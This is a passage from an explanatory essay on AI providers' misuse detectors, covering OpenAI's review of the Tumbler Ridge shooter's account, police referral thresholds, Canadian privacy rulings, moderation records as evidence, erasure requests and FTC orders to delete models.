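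The consequences of a self-harm alert depend on the provider's policy. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that OpenAI's earlier rules treated self-harm separately from threats to others, with internal flags meant to direct users to help. If a provider later sent such alerts to the police, the detector would work as before, but an alert could lead to police involvement instead of help.

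### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed. The company contacted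 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

So the detector correctly flagged the first account, but the judgement about its alert and the search for repeat offenders failed. More training data for the detector wouldn't obviously have fixed either failure. These facts also don't show that a police report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, because prevention would have depended on what the police found and what they could lawfully do.

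In the same letter, O'Leary said OpenAI had loosened its reporting criteria some months earlier. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to see a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. CP24 (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said AI companies couldn't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds and called for a national minimum standard.

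### What Canadian regulators have found

No privacy regulator had ruled on OpenAI's handling of the account by early December 2026. British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The investigation is about how ChatGPT uses personal data in its replies, including whether the replies might influence behaviour, so it may never settle whether OpenAI should have told the police.

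In May, Canadian regulators published findings about OpenAI's training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that the four regulators accepted that training on users' conversations served a legitimate need and wasn't inappropriate. But three found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because its filters couldn't keep sensitive information out and users didn't expect the training at the time. The findings don't address detectors, but a provider that trains detectors on Canadians' conversations could face similar questions about consent.

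### How a moderation record becomes evidence

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't say which countries received them, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing such figures.

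In one case that OpenAI cited, the company passed information about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his prompts, without ChatGPT's replies.

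If the lawyer is right, investigators received less information than a good detector does. The chatbot's replies can show whether the user was writing fiction, or whether the chatbot suggested the violent idea first. A provider may need only enough text to decide whether to ban a user, but a criminal defendant needs the whole exchange, the detector's score and the reviewer's reasons. A provider that refers cases to the police therefore has to keep a fuller record, perhaps for years.

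The record can also be evidence against the provider. Survivors, witnesses and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI for negligence over the shooting. The internal review helps their case because it shows what the company knew and when. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a US judge ordered the release of most of the attacker's conversations on 3 December. She allowed redactions for tactical advice and guidance on weapons and explosives.

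OpenAI had relied on British Columbia's privacy law and on the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge called the reference to British Columbia's law vague and held that OpenAI hadn't shown that the US Act applied to ChatGPT. She also noted that in more than a month, no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. That is weak evidence that nobody has such an interest in a conversation like the one about the former partner, who couldn't assert one without knowing about the conversation.

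Governments are also asking OpenAI for more data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for user content, including conversations, in the first half of 2026. That is nearly twice the 75 listed in its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the previous six months. Growth in ChatGPT's use may explain part of the rise. These requests are separate from the referrals OpenAI makes on its own initiative, but both draw on data the company has stored.

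After a case like Tumbler Ridge, a provider has strong reasons to report more accounts to the police. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts flagged for violence, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict standard, the provider reports five of the ten and 1% of the others, about 105 accounts in total. Under a looser one, it reports eight of the ten and 5% of the others, about 508 in total. The police would hear about three more attackers and about 400 more people who would not attack anyone. OpenAI has said it avoids over-enforcement partly because a police visit can be distressing, according to SeekYourSounds. A national standard could at least make legislators responsible for this trade-off and require providers to publish how many of their reports proved useful.

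### Erasure requests and retraining

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, for instance if the organisation no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. If the former partner asked for this, the provider might have to delete the conversation, the copy in the training set and any alert that mentioned her. But the right doesn't apply to data the provider needs for legal claims, so the provider may have to keep an alert that has become evidence. The provider also can't take back a report that the police have already acted on.

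Removing a person's details from a trained model is harder. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a large language model isn't currently feasible. Instead, it blocks the details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training, if it can verify that they belong to the person asking. Someone with a common name may not be able to prove this.

Blocking answers makes little sense for a detector that outputs only a score. Retraining is more realistic, since developers already replace their detectors regularly. A provider could delete the example from its training data immediately and train the next version without it. It could also split the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a small model on each and combine their scores. Deleting one conversation would then require retraining only one of the 20 models, although each would learn from fewer examples of rare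 misuse.

Retiring a model can also satisfy a regulator, at least partly. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before the Canadian regulators published their findings, and the federal commissioner counted this in the company's favour. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta still held that the company's models were built on scraped data for which it had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent.

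### Orders to delete models

The FTC has required companies to delete models built on wrongly used data. A clear example is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, when for most of them it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off.

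Everalbum had also used the photos to develop face recognition technology. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it extracted millions of faces from them and combined these with public datasets. It used some of the resulting technology in services it sold to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

The settlement imposed no fine, but it required Everalbum to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces from users who hadn't expressly consented, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule alone wouldn't guarantee the deletion of an anonymous model.

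A provider that promised not to train detectorsGPT on conversations and then used them to train one could face a similar order, and the FTC's current inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI covers privacy policies. But the Everalbum case depended on broken promises, so a similar case would be much harder to bring against a provider that had clearly told users about the training, even if they disliked it.

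The FTC has also acted against a system meant to prevent crime. In 2023, it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters without reasonable safeguards, and that false matches had led staff to follow, search and accuse innocent customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using such systems for five years and required it to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. An order like this can't reliably get every downloaded copy of a detector deleted, so a developer should make sure it had the right to use the training data before publishing the weights.
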